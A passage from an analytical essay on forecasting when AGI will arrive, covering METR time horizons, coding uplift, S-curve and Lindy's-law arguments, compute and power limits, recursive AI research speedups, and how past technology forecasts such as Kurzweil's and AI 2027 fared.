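By August 2026, the AI Futures Project itself described the horizon method as having "huge weaknesses". Its forecasters weren't sure what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The shape of the curve adds to the uncertainty, because a faster-than-exponential curve and an exponential one get further apart the higher they go. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the one parameter that controls this acceleration could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

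### Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers

The August update therefore gives most weight to a different proxy, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that no help from AI counts as zero. If U is today's uplift, U* is the threshold and T is the doubling time, the wait is

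T × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, the threshold would be reached after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028. The project's full model sets the threshold at 32, which adds less than four months. Kokotajlo prefers a slightly lower number because the model ignores that a company can also use AI to do coding tasks inefficiently.

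Uplift is a better proxy in one respect, since an automated coder is defined as a system that does the programmers' work. However, researchers know much less about today's uplift than about METR's horizons. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought people who expected AI to help had been less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 adds 23 months to Kokotajlo's estimate, and starting from 4 removes eight months. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters more here than uncertainty about the threshold.

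The project also tried a third proxy, the revenue of the leading AI company, and guessed how much that company would earn once it had an automated coder. All three proxies gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The reason is fairly weak because the same people chose the numbers for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the numbers.

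### Test scores as thresholds

A test score is a useful threshold because everyone can tell when a model reaches it. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 100% on their AGI score, and they justify it with the theory of human intelligence behind the test. A straight line through GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% reaches 90% in April 2028 and 100% in early 2029. Two models are too few for a serious forecast, and the last ten points could be the hardest to gain if they are the ones for memory storage.

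Even a nearly perfect score may not settle whether a system has general intelligence, as with GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A score can serve as a threshold only if forecasters agree beforehand that reaching it would count as general intelligence.

### What a wrong threshold costs

When a forecaster sets the threshold too low, general intelligence arrives later than predicted. The table gives the delay for each of the three doubling times that METR estimated in January 2026.

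| True threshold is higher by | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 100 times | 19 months | 29 months | 43 months |
| 1,000 times | 29 months | 43 months | 64 months |

When the proxy grows faster, an error in the threshold shifts the predicted date less. A tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, which take less than half as long with a doubling time of 89 days as with one of 196. Someone who trusts the faster trend can therefore know little about where the threshold lies and still give a useful date.

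This works only if the proxy includes everything that AGI needs. Suppose AGI requires both a one-year horizon, which arrives in November 2027, and the ability to learn on the job, which arrives in 2035. AGI then arrives in 2035. A forecaster who looks only at the horizon will predict 2027, and may add that even a thousandfold error in the threshold would only push the date to 2030. That forecast looks robust but is eight years too early, and faster growth in the horizon would not make AGI arrive any sooner.

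Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's own forecasters, thinks an automated coder might have to wait for better "epistemics and alignment", roughly meaning sound judgement and a reliable tendency to do what people intend. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, and skill can't make up for the shortfall, the uplift trend would slow as they became the main obstacle. He adds that weaknesses in both have already held uplift back, so the existing trend should partly reflect them.

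### How the definition moves the date

The same reasoning explains why demanding definitions of AGI give late dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI can't meet that definition until it reaches this level in the occupation that is hardest for it. The median expert gave 2050.

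The median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. If one person held both views, their overall probability would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which would be some time after 2050.

In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which only has to meet a fixed set of test criteria, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a stronger version. The difference in definition probably explains much of that four-year gap, since both forecasts come from the same site. It is harder to tell how much of the 22-year gap between Metaculus's date for the weak version and the institute's 2050 is due to definitions, because different people made those forecasts.

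The AI Futures Project's forecasters give dates for several milestones, which helps show how the definition affects the forecast. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that by November 2026 they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone closer to AGI, before 2028. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he disagreed with them even though they were using the same definition. Sarma and colleagues find that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

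## Judging whether the trend will continue

A forecaster who has a proxy, a fitted line and a threshold still needs the trend to last long enough to reach the threshold. No exponential trend lasts forever, but that doesn't show when a trend will end, so it isn't enough to conclude, as critics often do, that AI progress will soon level off.

### The S-curve objection

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its speed depends both on how much has grown already and on how much room is left. A rumour spreads slowly while few people know it, and slowly again once almost everyone does. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

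X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is almost the same as the exponential M · e^(α(t − t₀)). The exponential is only 1% higher than the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, 11% higher at 10% of the ceiling, and twice as high at half the ceiling.

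The table shows an invented quantity that has roughly doubled every year until today (year 6). The two S-curves level off at 10 and 100 times the exponential's current value.

| Year | S-curve, ceiling 640 | S-curve, ceiling 6,400 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 (today) | 58 | 63 | 64 |
| 8 | 183 | 246 | 256 |
| 10 | 394 | 883 | 1,024 |
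| 12 | 554 | 2,498 | 4,096 |

The curves differ by at most 9% up to today, but six years later the exponential is more than seven times as high as the lower S-curve. AI measurements are much too noisy to detect a 9% difference. For example, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Past data therefore can't show whether the ceiling is 640, 6,400 or far higher.

Modis gives a real example from American oil. An exponential fits cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and the two curves diverge only after production passes about 20% of its eventual total. For over 90 years, nobody could have told from the data alone that growth would slow.

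He tries to estimate the ceiling anyway. He thinks a process can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly 10% of its final size, and his examples put that point between 7% and 13%. In support, he also compares such processes to tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat while they are small. If he is right, a trend that already matters can grow at most about fourteenfold. Computers are a clear counterexample. They had already changed banking and science by 1980, and the computing power a dollar buys has since grown far more than fourteenfold.

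His population curves show how poorly the early part of an S-curve predicts its ceiling. The one he fitted to data since 1900 doesn't exceed about 10 billion people before 2100, while the one he fitted to data since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He puts the uncertainty in the larger number at up to 75% either way, which is far too little to account for the difference.

S-curves sometimes give good forecasts. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people expected them to keep rising steeply. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the next several years followed it. But he also fitted S-curves to internet use and announced that the boom was over for the time being, with a ceiling of 33% outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024, about two thirds of the world's population was online.

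In a reply that Eden, Moor and colleagues printed in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Kurzweil repeats his argument that progress in computing has continued through several S-curves. He adds that his argument covers only information technology, so car accidents and AIDS cases are irrelevant to it. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves adds up to a large one, which also levels off. Both can be right, because a large S-curve might level off in 2030 or in 2300. As Fisher and Severini point out, the belief that everything follows an S-curve needs as much scrutiny as the belief in exponentials that Modis criticises.

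*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares an exponential and an S-curve on Modis's own list of historical milestones. They fit about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the last point. However, the exponential puts the next milestone in 2009 and the S-curve in 2033. The exponential also predicted five new milestones by 2021, and Modis thinks none as important as nuclear energy or the internet has occurred. This is evidence against the exponential if his judgement of importance is right, but he has taken a side in the dispute.

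### An S-curve for METR's horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell in June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best horizon then was about two hours, so this curve levels off at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours. Even the bottom of METR's interval for it, five hours, was above the curve's ceiling.

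The S-curve had fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. A ten-minute error therefore counts the same in their comparison whether the horizon is 15 minutes or three hours, so the few newest models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

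The second model is more informative because it includes a reason for the slowdown. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the ability to reason at length before answering. If each component doubles every year, the horizon quadruples every year. When one component levels off, the horizon only doubles each year. When both have levelled off, the horizon stops growing unless somebody finds a third component.

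In Ge and colleagues' fit, the basic models passed their midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it can't show which forecast did better. Ge and colleagues say the data can't rule out either one. In their view, the dispute depends on whether researchers will find another improvement as large as reasoning.

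### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander argued against the S-curve objection in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a widely discussed essay published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that forecasters tend to predict this too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. His main example is the forecast by Ge and colleagues, which the next AI model contradicted.

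For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says to expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that someone who looks at a process at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before its end. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 he expects about seven more years. If T is the trend's age, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is

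T / (T + s)

With T = 7 and s = 2, this is 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

Alexander describes the rule both as an average and as a median, which lead to different forecasts. The formula makes seven years the median remaining time, while the average is infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the distribution that follows if the average remaining life is proportional to age. If the average remaining life equals the age, the chance of lasting s more years is the square of the expression above. The chance that the AI trend ends within two years then rises to 40%, and the median remaining time falls from seven years to just under three.

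Critics object that Lindy's law assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes, and that nobody has shown that technological trends follow that distribution. Human lifetimes, for example, don't follow it, since a person who has lived for 100 years won't live for another 100. The table shows how much the assumption matters for a trend that is seven years old.

| Assumption about how long trends last | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 7 years |
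|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, as a median | 22% | 50% |
| Lindy's law, as an average | 40% | 75% |
| Same risk of ending every year, average life of 7 years | 25% | 63% |
| Any length up to 10 years equally likely | 67% | 100% |

Another objection is that people don't notice trends at random moments. More people hear about a trend as it grows, so a typical observer may discover it near its end. Alexander would reply that his rule is for people who have no such information, and that anyone who knows of a limit should say what it is. That is fair, but optimists should have to give their reasons too. He admits that he doesn't know what the assumed distribution would mean for AI.

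The estimate from Lindy's law also depends on when the trend began. METR's time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the law implied that the slower trend would last about seven more years and the faster one little more than two. A forecaster who assumes the faster rate will last seven years is combining two different trends.

Alexander's examples don't test the rule, because he chose trends that had outlasted predictions of their end. The record for the speed of aircraft had risen for about 70 years by 1976, so under the rule it had only a 3% chance of stopping within two years, but it stopped that year. Neither one case like this nor three successes can show whether the rule's probabilities are right. A proper test would be to list many trends at some past date, without regard to what happened next, and check whether about half of them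 lasted as long again.

Even so, Lindy's law gives a rough idea of how much a forecast depends on the trend continuing. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 196 days, it will reach a work-year in January 2030, about three years and eight months after Alexander's essay. The chance that a trend dating from 2019 lasts that long is about 66% if Lindy's law gives its median remaining lifetime, and 43% if it gives the average. These probabilities don't account for errors in the slope, so a forecaster has to allow for those separately.

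### Inputs that have to keep growing

Knowing what drives a trend is a better basis for judging whether it will continue than knowing how long it has lasted. AI developers have improved their models by spending more money, buying better chips and finding more efficient algorithms. According to the reassessment of Cotra's forecast, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so computing itself accounts for the remaining 3.6-fold increase.

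If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, developers must spend about 2.6 times as much each year to keep up the 3.6-fold growth. If a training run costs $1 billion now, its successor will cost almost $120 billion in five years and about $800 billion in seven. Test scores can rise steadily until the year developers run out of money, so a smooth curve of scores doesn't show this problem.

The next table shows how METR's trend might slow if some of the inputs stopped growing. It assumes that each doubling of the time horizon continues to need the same proportional increase in effective compute.

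| What keeps improving | Effective compute per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 10.7-fold | 196 days |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.2-fold | 324 days |
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 3.8 years |

If developers stopped increasing their spending, the trend would slow but wouldn't reach a ceiling. The bottom row is an extreme case, but algorithmic progress could slow too, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. A forecast that allows for such a slowdown is more realistic than one that assumes either endless exponential growth or an S-curve that flattens next year.

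Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, increased its quarterly data-centre revenue about fifteenfold in three years, to $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Another fifteenfold increase would bring that revenue to more than $5 trillion a year, over 4% of the world's economic output. Nvidia has also gained factory capacity by outbidding other chip buyers. Once it has most of the available capacity, further growth will depend on new factories, which take years to build.

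Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the power needed for the largest training runs was more than doubling every year, and that one run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. If the largest run drew 10 gigawatts in 2030 and that figure doubled each year afterwards, by about 2036 a single run would need as much power as the whole United States uses today. Fast growth could therefore continue for several more years, but another decade at the same pace is very unlikely unless efficiency improves much faster or AI greatly enlarges the economy.

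### Diminishing returns

Moore's law shows that a steady trend can depend on rising effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad uses findings like this to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that if good ideas keep getting harder to find, an AI that improves itself will face the same difficulty.

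François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, made a similar argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, but he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while collections of algorithms were only a few times better. He concluded that exponentially growing effort produces roughly linear progress. These comparisons are his impressions rather than measurements, and it is hard to say what "twice as much progress in physics" would mean.

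Chollet supports the argument with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each and choose the discoveries with the most total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline and takes it as support for linear progress.

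But Chollet's numbers don't show an exponential decline, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact. The second achieves 39% of the first's, and the third 79% of the second's. Calculus shows that total impact in this model grows roughly with the square root of total effort, until researchers have collected about two thirds of the available impact. The square-root rule predicts about 816, 338 and 260 points for the three researchers, close to what he found. If effort doubles every year, its square root doubles every two years. Exponential growth in effort therefore produces slower exponential progress in Chollet's model, rather than linear progress, until the discoveries start to run out.

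His general point still holds after this correction. Progress still slows if effort stops growing, and any fixed set of discoveries eventually runs out. AI progress has been roughly linear on Epoch's capability index and exponential in METR's time horizon, and both trends are consistent with the view that AI needs a constant percentage increase in its inputs to keep its pace.

### AI that speeds up AI research

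Diminishing returns would matter less if AI systems could supply the growing effort themselves. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce still better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses this kind of feedback with the equation

dA/dt = k · A^r

where A is the level of AI, k is a constant and r describes how the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. AI that is more useful to researchers raises r, and ideas that are harder to find lower it. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic growth of Schmidhuber's milestones. The table starts from A = 1 and sets k to 0.5 per year.

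| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year but differ greatly after four. Economists call the middle case a knife-edge because it requires r to equal exactly 1, so feedback alone would be unlikely to produce a steady exponential.

The past trend doesn't require that coincidence, since most of the growth in effort has come from more money and staff, which are outside the loop. A smooth exponential so far is therefore compatible both with weak feedback that would fade once spending stopped rising and with feedback that is about to become the main source of growth.

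Chollet's essay also models an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster but adds only a fixed fraction of the knowledge the previous one added. Total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, the AI stops getting faster, and progress fades. This result follows from the assumed decline, which his simulation does little to support. With a milder decline, the same loop could keep accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that temporary slowdowns don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because faster growth later can make up for them.

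The evidence about the loop's current strength is mixed, since estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from 4% to fourfold. Even a fourfold speedup in coding would make a research project only 1.6 times faster if coding took half of the project's time. Instant coding would only double the project's speed, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

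Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI also show no sign of a runaway process. Neither finding rules out one starting later. A useful sign to watch for is progress continuing at the same rate when computing and staff grow more slowly, since that would show AI replacing these outside inputs.

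### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Some critics don't expect the present trend to lead to AGI, however long it lasts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and Gary Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

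Past trends, such as Kurzweil's computing curve, have continued through several paradigms, and METR's time horizon kept growing as developers moved from simple text prediction to models that reason. But a series of innovations can also end. The price of nails fell by more than 90% as manufacturers found one better method after another, then stopped falling in the mid-twentieth century. Past success in replacing old methods makes another replacement more likely, but doesn't determine when it will come.

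In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander tries to estimate the wait for a new paradigm. He dates the language model to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. By Lindy's law, the median wait for another advance as important as the language model is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within five. He argues that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm shouldn't assume that it is far away.

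This is a good argument against assuming that AGI is more than a lifetime away if it needs a new paradigm, but it is weaker support for extending the trend. If Lindy's law gives the current trend a median of seven more years and the next paradigm a median wait of nine, and the two are independent, the paradigm arrives before the trend ends only about 46% of the time. Alexander answers that they aren't independent, because AI companies have little reason to take risks on other methods while scaling works and would try many of them within months if it stopped. He expects progress to resume where language models left off and at the same rate. That starting point is plausible if the new method builds on the old one, but he gives little reason to expect the same rate, and Moore's law suggests that equally fast progress may take much more effort.

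Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much sharper break. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts a new kind of AI that needs far less computing to train than language models do. He thinks it might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with no more than 30 person-years of research. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime may already cost only about $200,000, so many groups could afford experiments on that scale. The commenter thinks that cheap computing and growing investment alone wouldn't justify putting the probability of AGI within ten years much above 25%, but that a new paradigm could also build on language models.

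If Byrnes is right, METR's horizon and the cost of training runs are poor predictors of when AGI will arrive, because neither measures progress on the method that will produce it. Language models could level off in 2028 and AGI could still arrive in 2029, or language models could improve for another decade without becoming AGI. His estimate of 30 person-years is a guess about a method nobody has demonstrated, so it isn't a better basis for predicting the date.

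## How earlier trend forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked thousands of older technology forecasts, and some recent AI forecasts can now be checked too. Nobody can yet compare a predicted date for AGI with the actual date.

### Trends against expert judgement

One of the largest checks of old technology forecasts began as work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know which forecasting methods to trust. Carie Mullins and other analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, compared the forecasts with what had happened. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes two rounds of this work. The first covered 310 forecasts. For the second, in 2012, the analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 of them specific enough to check, and established the outcome of 1,055.

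*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the main results. Of the nine forecast features compared, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates from this work as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

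A follow-up study supports the advantage of trends but not the drop after ten years. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spaceflight. A forecast succeeded if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

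| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess (calculated) | | 21% |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion, but still slightly less than half the time. Forecast length made almost no difference to the success rate, which stayed between 33% and 36%. This may be partly because the scoring rule allows an 18-year window for a 30-year forecast but only a six-year window for a ten-year forecast.

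The expert forecasts also did badly at predicting whether an event would happen, which Fye and colleagues had considered the experts' strength. After Mullins removed the outliers, the predicted event had happened for 19 of 58 expert forecasts and 52 of 78 quantitative ones.

However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. Half of the quantitative forecasts came from one United Nations study of urban and rural populations, which tend to change smoothly. Success rates for the quantitative forecasts ranged from 20% in a study of agriculture to 68% in a NASA study of space technology. The comparison therefore partly reflects how easy each subject was to forecast.

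Mullins also concludes that every method beats a random guess, even though expert opinion scored 16% and the random guess scored 21%. Her test could only detect a method that was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it isn't evidence that a method is better than guessing.

Muehlhauser had commissioned the follow-up for a grant-making foundation, but in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) he found it hard to learn much from either study. He wasn't convinced by their models of random guessing, and thought a simple baseline, such as extending the previous trend in a straight line, would be a better comparison. He also pointed out that many old forecasts were too vague to score. For example, the 1964 document contained a forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that only played chess well would count. Forecasters also rarely gave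 probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident or were making predictions they considered unlikely.

Computing seems to be easier to forecast than most technologies. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data didn't explain why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to arrive by the end of the century. Reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. This is encouraging for extending computing trends, although these forecasts were about particular products and abilities rather than general intelligence.

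### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gives a more direct test, because he predicted both computing trends and what they would lead to. Armstrong and colleagues divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer judged as many statements as they liked, in random order, for a total of 531 assessments. They accepted a prediction if it had come true by 2011, and considered whether it would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999.

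| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

On this count, 42% of the assessments were favourable. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found that 102 of 108 predictions (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%), were correct. A second group of volunteers was harsher than the first and judged 57% of the predictions false or weakly false, but Armstrong and colleagues trust that result less because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomised. The blogger Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at only 7%. Such large differences suggest that the score depends heavily on who is grading and how strictly.

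One of the nine volunteers judged all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the assessments. This probably didn't affect the results much, since giving each volunteer equal weight changes them by only about one percentage point.

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific, and take it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing. But they think his generous view of his own record shows that he uses feedback poorly, so they would trust his model more than his judgement. That is sensible, but we can't tell from the 42% how much of his success came from the model. Nobody in 1999 collected predictions for comparison from someone who followed the computer industry closely but had never seen an exponential chart, and such a person might have got many of the same predictions right.

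Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. In 2020, Armstrong had 34 volunteers judge 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and they rated more than half outright false. If the extra decade had mainly let short-term noise average out, his score should have improved.

### Hardware and what people did with it

Kurzweil's hardware predictions for 2009 were fairly accurate. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second, and by then a graphics card costing less than $400 could do that. He also expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The fastest one in late 2009 was about ten times slower, and supercomputers reached his figure around 2012.

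By 2019, the hardware had fallen further behind Kurzweil's forecast. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money to match a brain. That was about $6,000 in 2019, enough for six of Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Together they could do about 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, or 6.5 × 10^14 of the less precise kind that neural networks use. His prediction was too high by a factor of about 250 for ordinary calculations, or 30 for the less precise kind. If computing power doubled every year, as he assumed, even the smaller gap would take about five years to close.

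Ray Kurzweil's predictions about how people would use computers failed in a different way. He expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009, and keyboards and paper books to be rare by 2019. Speech recognition became very good during those years, but people kept typing. Typing is quiet and easy to correct, and it lets people think while they write, but trends in computing power don't measure these advantages.

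More computing power would have made the hardware predictions come true, but not the one about keyboards. These examples are only a small part of Kurzweil's list, so they don't establish separate success rates for the two kinds of prediction. They show why the same curve can be a decent guide to the price of computing and a poor guide to daily life. A forecast of AGI lies somewhere between the two, because it depends on much more than the quantity in the chart, though not on whether people like using the system.

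### METR's trend one year later

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, gives a newer test. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled every 207 days. The best model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The trend predicted a horizon of

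60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured 12 hours. Instead of 1.7 doublings, there had been almost 3.6, or one every 97 days.

Part of this difference may come from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3.6 hours. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, its horizon on the old tasks would have been about 7.7 hours. METR's statistical correction in March can't explain the difference, because the 12-hour figure already includes it.

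| Version of the result for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours | 3.8 times |
| Adjusted for the change of tasks | 7.7 hours | 2.4 times |
| Without tasks that had appeared in public | 7.2 hours | 2.3 times |
| Bottom of METR's interval | 5 hours | 1.6 times |

All four versions are above the forecast, so the 207-day trend underestimated progress, though it is hard to say by how much. Kwa and colleagues had warned that progress might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster who therefore assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted about seven hours, close to the values in the two middle rows of the table.

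The trend correctly predicted that the horizon would keep growing fast, when many critics expected a slowdown. It was also far more accurate than the S-curve of Ge and colleagues, which levelled off at about four hours. But its numerical forecast of 3.2 hours was too low by a factor of almost four after only a year. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to METR's data up to the end of 2025, gives an 80% interval for a one-year forecast that extends by a factor of nearly eight in each direction. An interval that wide around 3.2 hours would easily have included the actual 12 hours. An error of this size is therefore ordinary for such an erratic series, though a forecaster in early 2025 had less data from which to estimate the interval.

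Errors like this matter more in longer-range forecasts. At the 207-day rate, AI would have reached a 40-hour horizon in March 2028. If the secondhand report that GPT-6 Astra can finish about a working week of tasks is accurate, AI reached that horizon more than a year early.

METR's trend also forecast only the horizon. The horizon grew faster than the trend predicted, yet estimates in 2026 of how much AI speeds up programmers still ranged from 4% to fourfold. A forecaster who had known the 12-hour figure a year in advance couldn't have worked out how much more software people would write.

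### A scenario that moved too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario, which came out about two weeks after METR's trend and assumed that progress would accelerate, erred in the opposite direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

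One of the misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. *AI 2027* expected a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75%. Scores were rising, but the forecast was several months too early.

A pace of 65% puts the scenario further behind schedule over time. It forecasts that AI will match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028. The later stages would slip further, because each depends on AI having already sped up the research before it. But an average over several measures is a poor guide to any one of them, and progress in 2026 could have been faster or slower than in 2025.

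The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, as Kurzweil had done. Its verdict is more credible than his because it was unfavourable and because many of its predictions were numbers that outsiders could look up. Its predictions about AI's effects are harder to grade. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Outsiders can't measure this, and even the company would have to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

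METR's constant doubling time underestimated the pace of progress and *AI 2027* overestimated it, although their forecasters looked at much the same data in the same spring. Averaging the two forecasts might have been more accurate, but nobody could have known that beforehand, because both could have been too slow or both too fast.

### Panels that expected too little

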